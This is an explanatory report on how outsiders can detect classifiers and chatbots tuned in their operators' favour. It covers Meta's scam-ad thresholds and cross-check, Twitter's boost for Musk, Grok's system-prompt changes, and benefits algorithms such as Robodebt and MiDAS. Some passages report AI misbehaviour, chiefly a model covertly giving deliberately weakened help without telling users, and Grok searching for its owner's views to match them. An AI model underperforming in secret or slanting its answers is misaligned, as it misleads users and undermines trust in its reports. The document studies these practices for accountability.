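# How outsiders can check whether an AI classifier has been tuned to serve its operator

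## What does it mean to tune a classifier in its operator's favour?

A classifier is a computer system that sorts cases into categories, such as posts to allow or remove, images that are real or fake, and applicants who do or don't qualify for a benefit. Some classifiers are purpose-built programs that output a number, while others are large language models, the technology behind chatbots, asked for a verdict. According to Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, a machine-learning classifier now looks at content first on almost all the major social media platforms, and people mostly handle edge cases and appeals.

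The operator of a classifier is the company or public body that runs it and can change it. Outsiders are everyone without the operator's internal access, including users, researchers, journalists, auditors, courts and regulators. Operators change their classifiers all the time, mostly for ordinary reasons. Spam and hate speech take new forms, so a model gets worse if nobody retrains it, as the Trust & Safety Professional Association explains in its teaching material. Self-serving tuning is an undisclosed change to a classifier that shifts its verdicts in favour of the operator's interests. For example, a social network might remove more of the posts that criticise it, or an insurer might reject more claims to save money.

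### From a post to a removal

For example, a social network might use a classifier to check every post for harassment, and a user might post an angry complaint there about the network's billing.

The classifier was trained before the user wrote that post. The operator gathered old posts, people labelled each one as harassment or not, and the model learned to reproduce the labels. An operator who wanted fewer complaints could add angry billing complaints to the harassment examples, or tell the labellers that naming an executive counts as abuse. Nothing in the program's code would mention the company afterwards. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) points out that the code of such a system shows only the learning method, while the decision rule comes from the data.

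The trained model gives the complaint a score from 0 to 1, its confidence that the post is harassment. The operator can change the score by retraining the model or by feeding it extra information, such as who wrote the post. The operator also sets the threshold, the score above which the system acts on a post. In an example from the TSPA, the system removes anything above 0.99 and sends anything between 0.8 and 0.99 to a human reviewer. If the complaint scores 0.85, it goes to a reviewer, who might well leave it up. But if the operator lowers the removal threshold to 0.8 for posts that name the company, the system removes the complaint without human review.

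When a classifier moderates posts, a false positive is a lawful post that it removes, and a false negative is a violation that it misses. Raising the threshold for removal gives fewer false positives but more false negatives, so there is no neutral setting that an outsider could hold the operator to. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, openly raised its thresholds in early 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describe this change along with extra layers of review, and say that mistaken enforcement in the United States fell by half. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta ascribed partly to this work and partly to more people sharing such material. An operator can also tune a classifier to favour particular groups, for example by wrongly removing more of its critics' posts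 and missing more of its customers' violations.

Another method is an exemption list, which names accounts or cases that the normal rule skips or treats more gently. Meta's cross-check system, which has run since 2013, gives some users' posts additional review before Meta acts on them. About 660,000 users and entities were on its lists in October 2021, including journalists, human rights defenders, politicians and high-value advertisers, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. Meta gives "to protect revenue" as one reason for including the advertisers. Until September 2020, most employees could add a name. Meta says its reviewers apply the same content rules to everyone on the lists. Even if that is true, a second review before removal is an advantage that other users lack. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, criticised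 the programme for putting business concerns first. Meta then accepted many of the board's recommendations but declined those that would have revealed more about who is in the programme, according to Engadget's *Meta agrees to change VIP 'cross-check' program*.

Human review gives the operator less visible ways to favour itself. It writes the reviewers' guidance, decides what they see beside the post, and orders the queue, so it can leave a critic's case at the back for a week. The last step is deciding what to do with the post. Authors can easily notice a removal, while a lower ranking leaves the post up but shows it to fewer people. An operator that switched from removing posts to ranking them lower would probably get fewer complaints.

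### When a language model gives the verdict

A language model keeps most of this machinery and adds to it. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the usual arrangement. The operator joins three pieces of text into one prompt *q*: a task instruction, the policy and the content. The model then yields a probability that the content breaks the policy,

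$$P(y = 1 \mid q),$$

and the operator compares that probability with a threshold τ. The example prompt in the paper also contains the account's name, its bio and its stated country. A model that reads the author's name needs no separate exemption list, because one sentence in the policy could tell it to be lenient with some authors and strict with others.

Such a sentence is easy to add. Neumann, Turk and colleagues note that an operator can reconfigure this kind of moderation by editing the prompt, with no retraining. They also warn that such instructions steer a model unreliably, so an operator might get more or less than it wanted. *Case as Judge* (2026) cautions that even minor changes in a policy's wording can alter decisions on the same content. A sudden shift in verdicts is therefore weak evidence that anyone intended it.

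The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that an operator gives a model before the user's input. It often has several layers. The company that built the model writes one, the company that deploys it adds another, and each may be unable to read the other's. To measure the effect of placement alone, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, gave six commercial models the same information about 50 demographic groups, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message. They asked the models to describe the groups and to rank them for scarce resources. All six models gave more biased descriptions when the information was in the system prompt, and the gap grew with the size of the model. In the ranking tasks, the system prompt could also shift results further from the baseline than a user's message did. Users of a deployed product don't see the system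 prompt, and asking the model for it isn't a reliable way to find out what it contains, since some providers tell their models to refuse.

Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, so the choice of sources affects the verdict. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, found a line in its system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could find it because xAI had left the prompt open to view. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder, said an employee had added the line without asking anyone and that xAI reverted it once people pointed it out. That July, xAI changed the prompt again, telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and users complained of a tilt to the right, according to *Users accuse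 Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). An operator could get a similar result by dropping certain sites from the search tool, which would not show up in a published prompt.

### Error, bias, policy or self-interest

The billing complaint could disappear for at least four reasons, and these can look the same to an outsider.

One kind of error is random, meaning it is unrelated to whom it affects. In March 2021, for example, a bug caused Twitter to suspend people for up to 12 hours for tweeting the word "Memphis".

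Unintended bias is a steadier pattern that nobody chose. The TSPA gives the example of people who are often the targets of hate speech. Their posts about it share its vocabulary, so classifiers make more mistakes on them. Something similar could easily happen to a company's critics. Angry complaints resemble harassment, so a harassment classifier may remove them more often than other posts even if nobody tuned it to favour the company. This is the hardest explanation for an outsider to rule out, because it produces the same disparity that tuning would.

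A third possibility is a policy that the operator has published and that people dislike, such as Meta's higher thresholds. The remaining explanation is self-serving tuning, which requires both secrecy and a benefit to the operator. Some cases are hard to classify. When the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model gave deliberately weakened help with building highly capable AI, without notifying the user. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* reports that the system card, a technical document about the model, disclosed the practice. People who build advanced AI include Anthropic's competitors, so the limit could have benefited the company whatever its purpose was. Anthropic backed down after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage", according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude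 Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). A reader of the system card would call this a disputed policy, but a developer who got a poor answer and took it for the model's best would have reason to call it self-serving tuning.

Tests can show that a classifier treats posts differently, but not whether its operator intended it to. An outsider can send a system two posts that differ only in whether they name the operator, and count how often it removes each one. If the counts differ, naming the operator caused the difference, but the test doesn't show why. Kroll and colleagues cite an experiment in which Amit Datta and colleagues changed the gender in users' advertising settings and saw a change in how often advertisements for high-paying jobs appeared. The experiment showed that the setting caused the change, but could not identify the mechanism. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as internal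 messages, a witness or the text of a prompt. A large, undisclosed difference is worth finding even when its cause is unknown, because it gives a regulator or court something definite to ask the operator about.

### The four claims to check

Leaving intent aside, an outsider wants to check four claims:

1. The rule that the operator published is the rule it applies.
2. The operator applies it alike to its friends, its critics and its rivals.
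3. The version that the outsider examined is the version in use.
4. The operator has not changed that version since.

Any of them can fail while the others hold. Extra review for big advertisers treats them better than everyone else without changing the written rule. An operator could show auditors a clean copy and run a different one for the public. It could also pass an honest examination and edit the prompt a month later.

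The claims draw on what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, which means that an operator announces its rules and applies them consistently in every case. They want the operator to fix and record its policy before it knows whom the policy will affect, so that it cannot design the rule around a particular person. They also want each decision to be reproducible from the policy and the inputs, with any random element beyond the control of interested parties, so that an operator cannot rerun the program until it gets the result it wants. Disclosing the rule does not give people this assurance, because they can still wonder whether the operator used it in their own case, and a system that keeps learning may no longer follow the disclosed rule by the time they read it. Procedural regularity also does not make a rule good. A benefits office that published a harsh rule and applied it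 evenly would satisfy all four claims.

### How targeting disappears in an average

The claim of equal treatment is the hardest to check from the figures that operators usually publish. Suppose, for example, that a platform has 1,000,000 lawful posts, of which 2,000 criticise the operator. At first the classifier wrongly removes 1% of the critical posts and 1% of the rest. The operator then tunes it to wrongly remove 20% of the critical posts, leaving the rate for the rest unchanged.

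| | Critical posts | Other lawful posts | All lawful posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of posts | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrongful removals before tuning | 20 (1%) | 9,980 (1%) | 10,000 (1%) |
| Wrongful removals after tuning | 400 (20%) | 9,980 (1%) | 10,380 (1.038%) |

Critics now lose posts at twenty times the old rate, but the overall rate has risen only from 1% to 1.038%. Even if the operator deleted every critical post, the overall rate would reach only 1.198%. Ordinary accidents can have a far larger effect. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mention a bug that more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025.

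Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is no more sensitive. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at around 91% for Facebook. If the imaginary platform also started at 91%, its 10,000 wrongful removals would be among about 111,000 in total, and the tuning would lower precision to 90.7%, which still rounds to 91%.

Measured precision could even go up. Operators estimate it by having people re-label a sample of removed posts. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), written from inside Meta, describes this figure as produced within the system it measures and rarely checked. If the labellers follow the same slanted guidance as the classifier, they will count the 400 deleted complaints as correct removals, and the tuned system will look slightly more accurate than the untuned one.

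An outsider can detect the tuning much more easily by looking at critics' posts separately. Among 100 lawful critical posts, the outsider would expect one removal before the tuning and about 20 after it, a gap that chance would almost never produce. But a random sample of 1,000 lawful posts would contain only two critical ones on average. So the outsider needs separate figures for the group that the operator has a reason to mistreat, and has to find the posts that have been removed.

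### The Digital Services Act

Much of what outsiders can demand from online platforms comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services. According to the European Commission's *The Digital Services Act*, a platform that removes someone's content must explain why in a statement of reasons, and the user can appeal to the platform itself or to an out-of-court dispute body. Services that reach about a tenth of the EU's population each month, or 45 million people, have further duties. Among other things, they must assess and reduce the systemic risks they create, undergo independent audits, give researchers access to data, keep a public repository of advertisements and explain their algorithms to regulators (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. On 31 August 2026 it designated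 ChatGPT a very large online search engine, with until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). According to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but it is unclear how far the designation covers answers that the chatbot gives without searching. They argue that the risk assessment should in any case cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources. The Act applies only to online services, so it doesn't cover the software that a benefits office or an insurer uses to judge claims.

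## Which cases of self-serving moderation are documented, and how did they come to light?

The best-documented cases come from Meta, Twitter and xAI. Company insiders, or users who noticed something odd, revealed most of what is known about them. Meta's treatment of scam advertisers is the most detailed case because a reporter obtained documents that gave the thresholds Meta used.

### Meta's rules for scam advertisers

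Meta's automated systems estimate how likely each advertiser is to be a fraudster. In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters used a cache of internal documents to report how the company acted on those estimates. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the reporting, which later won a Pulitzer Prize. Meta banned an advertiser only if the estimated chance of fraud was at least 95%. It charged advertisers below that threshold more to win its ad auctions if it still considered them likely scammers, a practice it called "penalty bids".

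A threshold for bans implies a judgement about which mistake is worse. An operator that bans everyone whose probability of fraud is at least *t*, and nobody below it, is acting as if a wrongful ban were

$$\frac{t}{1-t}$$

times as bad as leaving a fraudster in business. At 95% the ratio is 19. If Meta's estimates were accurate, it would have kept all of a group of 100 advertisers of whom it expected 90 to be fraudsters, though at a higher price. This isn't damning by itself, since a ban can ruin an honest shop. But the two mistakes fall on different people. Meta loses a customer when it bans an honest advertiser, while users bear most of the loss when it keeps a dishonest one.

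Other rules are harder to explain as caution. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after it had collected at least eight flags for financial fraud, but some bigger spenders, known internally as "High Value Accounts", could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. According to one document, in the first half of 2025 the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would lose Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. According to another, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with the highest legal risk. Even if the team had used its entire limit on those ads, it could have cut less than 4% of that income. A revenue limit does not depend on how certain the classifier is, so it is better evidence of a business motive than the 95% threshold.

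In December 2025 Horwitz and his colleague Engen Tham described an exemption for ads bought through Meta's top Chinese agencies. When the automated systems flagged such an ad, it stayed up until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. In May 2025 Meta's staff looked at 800 accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month, and found that protected accounts had paid for more than three quarters of them. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high".

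Horwitz tested the exemption himself by buying ads through resellers of agency accounts. The ads promised a 10% weekly return and reached more than 20,000 people. In an earlier test without an agency, Meta's systems had immediately shut down a flagged ad. A few ads bought by one reporter are a small sample, but the result is consistent with the documents.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave "a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He called an internal estimate that scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of Meta's 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, "rough and overly-inclusive". Meta told the technology newsletter Platformer that the true share was lower but gave no figure (*Meta has a scam problem*). Stone also said that tests of penalty bids had shown fewer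 scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. If so, the bids were probably not a way to make money from fraud, although they still brought in more than Meta would have earned by banning the same advertisers.

Stone's other evidence was that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The drop is encouraging but not conclusive, because people may stop reporting if nothing happens when they do. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scammers who messaged users.

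The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, citing the Reuters articles. The Consumer Federation of America followed in April 2026, California's Santa Clara County in May and Rhode Island in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). Rhode Island wants the court to appoint a monitor and make Meta give up its profits from scam ads.

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act. The Commission said Meta had not properly assessed how serious scam ads were or done enough to detect the fake accounts behind them, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). In a press release quoted in Smalley's *European Commission* (2026), the Commission said the risk had "remained largely unchanged" over Meta's first four annual risk assessments.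 Meta rejects the findings and can contest them before a final decision.

The Commission, a regulator with legal powers, had been investigating Meta since April 2024 when Reuters published, but the public learned of the 95% threshold and the revenue limit from a leak. Officials who relied on Meta's public ad archive could also have got too favorable a picture, because Meta had cleaned up the results of searches it expected regulators to run.

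### Facebook's cross-check programme

Under its cross-check system, Meta gives selected users' posts an extra review before removing them. The system became widely known in September 2021, when the Wall Street Journal described it using documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied before leaving the company. The Journal reported that cross-check covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020, while Meta gave a figure of 660,000 users and entities for October 2021.

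The Oversight Board already knew that cross-check existed, but not much more. In October 2021, it said that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming" about the programme. When Facebook asked the Board to rule on Donald Trump's suspension, it did not mention cross-check until the Board asked whether Trump's account had gone through ordinary moderation, even though one of Facebook's own questions was about how to treat political leaders' accounts. Facebook also told the Board that cross-check applied to a "small number of decisions", and later admitted that it should not have said so. An oversight body that depends on the operator for its information can miss a lot, even when it asks a good question.

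Facebook defended the system by saying it prevented mistakes. In *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System*, Clegg (2021), then the company's head of global affairs, asked the Board to examine the programme and gave the example of journalists reporting from conflict zones, whose posts a hurried reviewer might mistake for violations. The defence has some merit. Meta told the Board that it made about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even with 99% accuracy it would make a million mistakes a day.

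In its December 2022 opinion, the Oversight Board accepted the need for second reviews but found that Meta had chosen whom to protect largely according to its own business interests. A listed user's flagged post stayed up while it waited for review. A decision took more than five days on average, long enough for a viral post to get most of its views. The reviewers could consider the post's context and apply all of Meta's exceptions. Ordinary users' posts were much less likely to reach such a reviewer.

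The Board also found no sign that Meta tracked whether cross-check made decisions more accurate than its normal process did. If cross-check was meant to prevent mistakes, Meta should have measured how many it prevented. Without that figure, neither Meta nor anyone else could distinguish corrected mistakes from favours to important users. In mid-2022, about a third of the content in the system also could not be appealed to the Board.

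Meta said in March 2023 that it would carry out 11 of the Board's 32 recommendations in full and 15 in part. It rejected five and was still assessing one. It agreed to separate users listed for business reasons from those listed on human rights grounds "wherever possible", but refused to reveal who was enrolled or to publish all the detailed criteria. Meta argued that publishing the criteria would make the system easier to manipulate. That is a fair worry about spammers, but a less convincing reason to hide the names of large advertisers and politicians, whose accounts the Board wanted Meta to mark publicly.

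The programme has continued. Meta renamed its list-based part in April 2024, and in March 2025 it asked the Board how to extend extra review to more users, according to Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a review of its own first five years, credits Meta with addressing the bias. The Board had more access than most outsiders and may well be right, but it was reporting on its own success, and the public can't check the claim without the list.

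### Twitter's boost for Elon Musk's posts

On 13 February 2023, many people found their Twitter feeds full of posts by Elon Musk, who had bought the company the previous October. The next day, Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system* explained why, citing internal documents and people familiar with the events. Musk's post about the Super Bowl had received about 9.1 million views, against nearly 29 million for President Biden's. On the night of the game, Musk's deputies told engineers they would lose their jobs if they didn't fix his engagement, and about 80 people worked on it.

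This system ranks posts rather than removing them, so the operator changes a score instead of a ban threshold. According to Platformer, engineers multiplied the score of Musk's posts by 1,000, which put them above everyone else's. They also let his posts bypass the quality filters and the rule that stops one account from flooding the feed. The change was known internally as a "power user multiplier" and applied only to Musk. Some engineers thought there was a real fault to correct, because they estimated that his posts appeared only about half as often as they should have. But correcting a fault of that size would require a factor of roughly two.

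Musk denied the story. According to Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a ‘disgruntled employee’*, Musk said a review of his likes and views over six months showed no boost, and that a bug had briefly given replies the same prominence as ordinary posts. He blamed a disgruntled employee and said Twitter would take legal action. The two reporters stood by their work. By then, Platformer had reported that the factor was below 1,000 but that a boost remained.

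Independent evidence came from researchers who happened to be collecting Twitter feeds at the time. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared the feed that Twitter's algorithm chose for each user with the same user's chronological feed. For each account, the researchers subtracted the number of its posts in the chronological feeds from the number in the algorithmic ones. Musk's account had by far the largest surplus.

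This supports Platformer's account but doesn't prove it. The measure is a difference between raw counts, so an author whom many people in the sample follow can have a large surplus without special help. Musk had about 129 million followers, and a ranking system that rewards engagement would probably have favoured him anyway. The audit can't show how much of his surplus came from a multiplier. Still, the measurements make Musk's denial harder to believe, and the employees' account explains how the boost would have worked.

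### Grok's instructions

The system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok changed several times in 2025 in ways that suited Musk, the company's owner. These changes were to plain English sentences, unlike those in the Meta and Twitter cases.

The February instruction about Musk and Trump, which users spotted in the open prompt, protected xAI's owner and the president he was then working for. xAI said an employee added it without approval. If so, the employee tuned the system rather than the operator, but one person was able to change the answers given to millions of users without anyone at xAI checking first.

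Something similar happened within three months. On 14 May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that Musk had promoted, in reply to questions about unrelated subjects. Users noticed at once because the answers made no sense. The next day, xAI said that someone, whom it didn't name, had made an unauthorised change to the prompt in the early morning that told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, require a review before employees could change them, and set up a team to monitor answers around the clock. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, it might have lasted much longer.

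xAI made the July changes deliberately, after Musk complained in June that Grok was repeating what the established media said. It added the instruction about media bias and another telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. People could read both instructions in the published prompt. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler, and xAI deleted the line about political incorrectness. In its apology, the company blamed a separate update to the code around the model, which it said had been live for about 16 hours and had made Grok imitate extremist posts by users. xAI is very unlikely to have intended the outburst, which embarrassed it. The instruction about media bias is closer to self-serving tuning, but because xAI had published it, it counts as a disputed policy.

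In the same week, users who asked the new Grok 4 for its opinion on controversial subjects saw in its displayed steps that it was searching for Musk's posts. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this with a question about Israel and the Palestinians, and found nothing in the prompt that told the model to do it. xAI said that the model, when asked what it thought, searched for its maker's views to match them, and changed the prompt to discourage this. The answers may have leaned towards the owner's views without anyone intending it, and reading the prompt would not have revealed the problem.

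In November 2025, users collected answers in which Grok rated Musk above famous athletes and thinkers, including one that called him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk said that people had manipulated the chatbot with adversarial prompts. Such manipulation does happen, and collections of screenshots are weak evidence against it because nobody can tell how many ordinary answers the users left out.

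### Accusations that investigation did not bear out

People often accuse platforms of political tuning, and some of the accusations start from a real disparity. One such accusation concerned the spam filter in Google's Gmail, which is a classifier. Hassan Iqbal and colleagues at North Carolina State University sent political emails from the 2020 US campaign to test accounts and found that Gmail marked far more of the Republican candidates' messages as spam than the Democrats'. The Republican National Committee complained to the Federal Election Commission that Google was in effect making an illegal contribution to the Democrats.

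Google replied that the filter responded to users' behaviour, such as which messages they marked as spam. The Commission dismissed the complaint in January 2023, finding that Google ran the filter for commercial reasons. Iqbal and colleagues had not claimed that the bias was deliberate. They had also found that Outlook and Yahoo leaned the other way, which suggests that such a gap can arise without political bias at Google. The disparity alone therefore could not support the accusation, though none of this proves that Google's filter was fair to both parties.

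A partial example comes from Twitter. Earlier research had suggested that its algorithm favoured right-leaning accounts after Musk took over, and the ranking code the company released in 2023 contained labels for Democrats, Republicans and Musk. Twitter said it used the labels only to collect statistics, and removed them. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) found that right-leaning accounts did gain visibility, but probably because they posted more agitating material and were closer to Musk, both of which were associated with more exposure.

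The study is evidence against a rule that favoured the right as such, but it doesn't quite clear Twitter. If Twitter artificially boosted Musk's own posts, accounts close to him may have benefited too, and an outsider who tested only for party bias would have missed that favouritism.

### How each case came to light

| Case | What first revealed it | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's rules for scam advertisers | Leaked documents | A reporter's test ads, statements by Meta |
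| Cross-check | Leaked documents | The Oversight Board's review |
| Twitter's boost for Musk | Users' observations, then employees and leaked documents | Researchers' comparison of feeds |
| Grok, February 2025 | Visible prompt | xAI's confirmation |
| Grok, May 2025 | Users' observations | xAI's confirmation |
| Grok's instructions on the media, July 2025 | Visible prompt | Users' observations |
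| Grok 4's searches for Musk's views | Users' observations | Willison's test, xAI's confirmation |

No auditor or regulator appears in the middle column, and researchers appear only in the right-hand one. Seven cases are too few to show that audits and research are useless, and several date from before the DSA's audits began. But so far, only leaks have revealed the details that operators most wanted to keep private, such as the revenue limit.

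The table includes only cases that were discovered, and undiscovered cases are probably different. About 80 people worked on Musk's engagement, so a leak was likely, and the May version of Grok gave absurd answers in public. But a few engineers could retrain a harassment model to remove a fifth of the posts criticising their employer, and most of the people who wrote them would see only an ordinary removal notice. The number of known cases is therefore weak evidence of how common self-serving tuning is. It also doesn't show that Musk's companies do more of it than others, since reporters and users watch them unusually closely and Grok's prompts were easy to read.

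### What protects the insiders

Anyone who leaks a threshold or a prompt risks dismissal and a lawsuit, as Musk's threat against Platformer's alleged source illustrates. Whistleblower laws reduce the risk, but they generally protect reports of illegal conduct, and it may be legal for a company to promote its owner's posts.

In the EU, Directive 2019/1937 protects workers who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, including consumer protection and data protection, if they have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. An employer may not retaliate, and if it dismisses someone after a report, it has to prove it had another reason. Workers can report internally or go straight to an authority. Going to the press is riskier, because the directive protects it mainly when the authorities have failed to act in time, when there is an imminent danger to the public, or when an official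 report would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing.

The directive's list does not name the DSA, so a moderator who reports a secret exemption may have to show that it also broke other rules, such as those against misleading consumers. National laws can offer broader protection. The Commission has accepted anonymous tips about breaches of the DSA since April 2024, which helps people stay anonymous but gives them no new rights if their employer identifies them. Since August 2026, the directive has also covered breaches of the EU's AI Act.

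The United States has no general federal law for private-sector whistleblowers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected shareholder fraud or certain other offences to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. The Dodd-Frank Act gives people who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission stronger remedies, and a reward of 10% to 30% of the money collected if the penalties exceed $1 million. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation does not cover people who report only internally.

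Haugen used this route when she sent the SEC documents and argued that Facebook had misled its investors. An employee at Meta who knew about the revenue limit on scam enforcement could try the same argument. Twitter's engineers had a weaker position because Musk had taken the company private months before the boost, and it would have been hard to say which investors the company had defrauded with the multiplier.

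State law fills part of the gap. California, where Meta is based and Twitter was at the time, forbids employers from punishing workers who tell the government, or someone in the company with authority to deal with it, about what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. The state's newer AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and protects some employees of leading AI developers, but it covers catastrophic risks, not slanted verdicts. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover giving the same document to a journalist.

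## What has exposed faulty or self-serving systems in benefits and insurance?

Benefits offices and insurers use classifiers to decide whose claims to pay, whose to refuse and whom to investigate. The operator's interest is clearer here than in moderation, because refusing a claim often saves the operator money. An insurer that wrongly refuses a $10,000 treatment keeps the $10,000 unless the patient challenges the refusal. Ministers may already have included a benefits office's expected savings in a budget, though officials don't keep the money themselves.

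People who lose a benefit also have stronger rights than people whose posts are removed. Public bodies in most democracies must give reasons for a refusal, and the claimant can challenge it before a tribunal or court. Someone with private insurance can enforce their contract. Once a case reaches court, a judge can order the operator to hand over internal documents like those from Meta that became public only through leaks. Payslips or medical notes can often settle whether a decision was right, while people may never agree on whether an angry post is harassment.

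### Averaged incomes in Australia and Michigan

Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded repayments from welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019. The welfare agency compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. If someone didn't explain a gap, which usually took old payslips, the system divided their annual income by 26 and assumed they had earned that average every fortnight.

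Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job, and truthfully reported no income while claiming benefits in the second half. Averaged over the year, those earnings come to A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would treat the person as having hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The rule works only for people with steady wages, and people whose work comes and goes are more likely to need benefits.

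Bernard Murphy, the Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021, said the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. The government had collected A$751 million of that.

Recipients spotted the error early and gathered their stories on a website, Not My Debt. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an average did not prove a debt. The government didn't appeal or change its method, and because the tribunal didn't publish such rulings, other recipients couldn't cite them. The scheme ended only after Victoria Legal Aid took two recipients' cases to the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded there that one recipient, Deanna Amato, had a debt with no lawful basis.

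In 2023, a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might need a change in the law. The proposal ministers approved in 2015 left this out and promised savings of more than A$1 billion. The evidence shows a financial motive and the concealment of a legal problem, though not that anyone set out to invent false debts.

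Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with harsher consequences. From October 2013, its MiDAS system divided the quarterly wages an employer reported evenly across the weeks and flagged claimants whose weekly reports differed. It sent them an online questionnaire, often to accounts they no longer checked. If they didn't answer within ten days, the system recorded a finding of fraud. They then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and the agency could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

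Claimants' lawyers and local journalists exposed the problem, and the agency reviewed its findings under pressure from a federal lawsuit and members of Congress. Of the 40,195 findings of fraud that the system had made alone by August 2015, 85% were wrong. Staff had taken some part in another 22,589, and 44% of those were also wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but the 44% error rate is a good reason not to assume that human involvement guarantees accuracy.

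The agency kept the penalties, and its penalty fund grew from about $3 million to more than $150 million in around five years. That gave it a strong incentive to leave a faulty system running, but no court hearing the lawsuits found that officials had designed it to accuse innocent people. In 2022 Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action, after the state's supreme court ruled that victims could seek damages.

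### Risk scores in the Netherlands

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) linked records from several public bodies on matters such as work, taxes, debts and housing, and flagged addresses where fraud seemed more likely. Municipalities used it in a few neighbourhoods, mostly poor ones. Privacy groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, and the government did not appeal.

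The government refused to disclose SyRI's risk model or its indicators, arguing that fraudsters would adapt to them, and it didn't tell people when the system flagged them. The court therefore had no way to look for false accusations or a hidden motive, and it found neither. The judges also could not check whether SyRI discriminated against poor people or migrants, and they counted this secrecy against the law that authorized the system. An outsider who sues on these grounds can win without proving that anyone tuned the system. But the case left the public with no idea how accurate SyRI had been.

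Journalists got much further with a welfare-fraud model in Rotterdam. Between 2017 and 2021 the city used it to rank about 30,000 recipients by their risk of breaking the rules, and investigated people with the highest scores. The model used 315 pieces of information about each recipient and was trained on 12,707 past investigations. The consultancy Accenture built the first version. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, requested the model under freedom of information law, and the city handed over the model file and, by accident, the training data. Lighthouse and the magazine WIRED published their results in March 2023.

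The reporters reran the model on invented people, changing one characteristic at a time. Scores rose for women, for parents and for people who spoke little Dutch, so the increases added up for a single mother with poor Dutch. The model was also not much better than chance at finding people who had broken the rules. Some inputs recorded whether a caseworker had written a comment but not whether it was favourable, so praise could raise a person's score.

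This looks like bad design. The reporters found no sign that anyone had skewed the model on purpose, and although Rotterdam had an interest in recovering money, a model that picks the wrong people wastes investigators' time. The city had already stopped using the model in 2021, the year its own audit office warned of biased results. Rotterdam was also unusually open with its files. Lighthouse had asked authorities across Europe for similar ones, mostly without success.

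### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

In the United States, the most closely watched case concerns Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's Medicare health insurance, which mainly covers people over 65. The government pays the insurer a largely fixed amount per member, so the insurer saves money on each day of care it doesn't cover.

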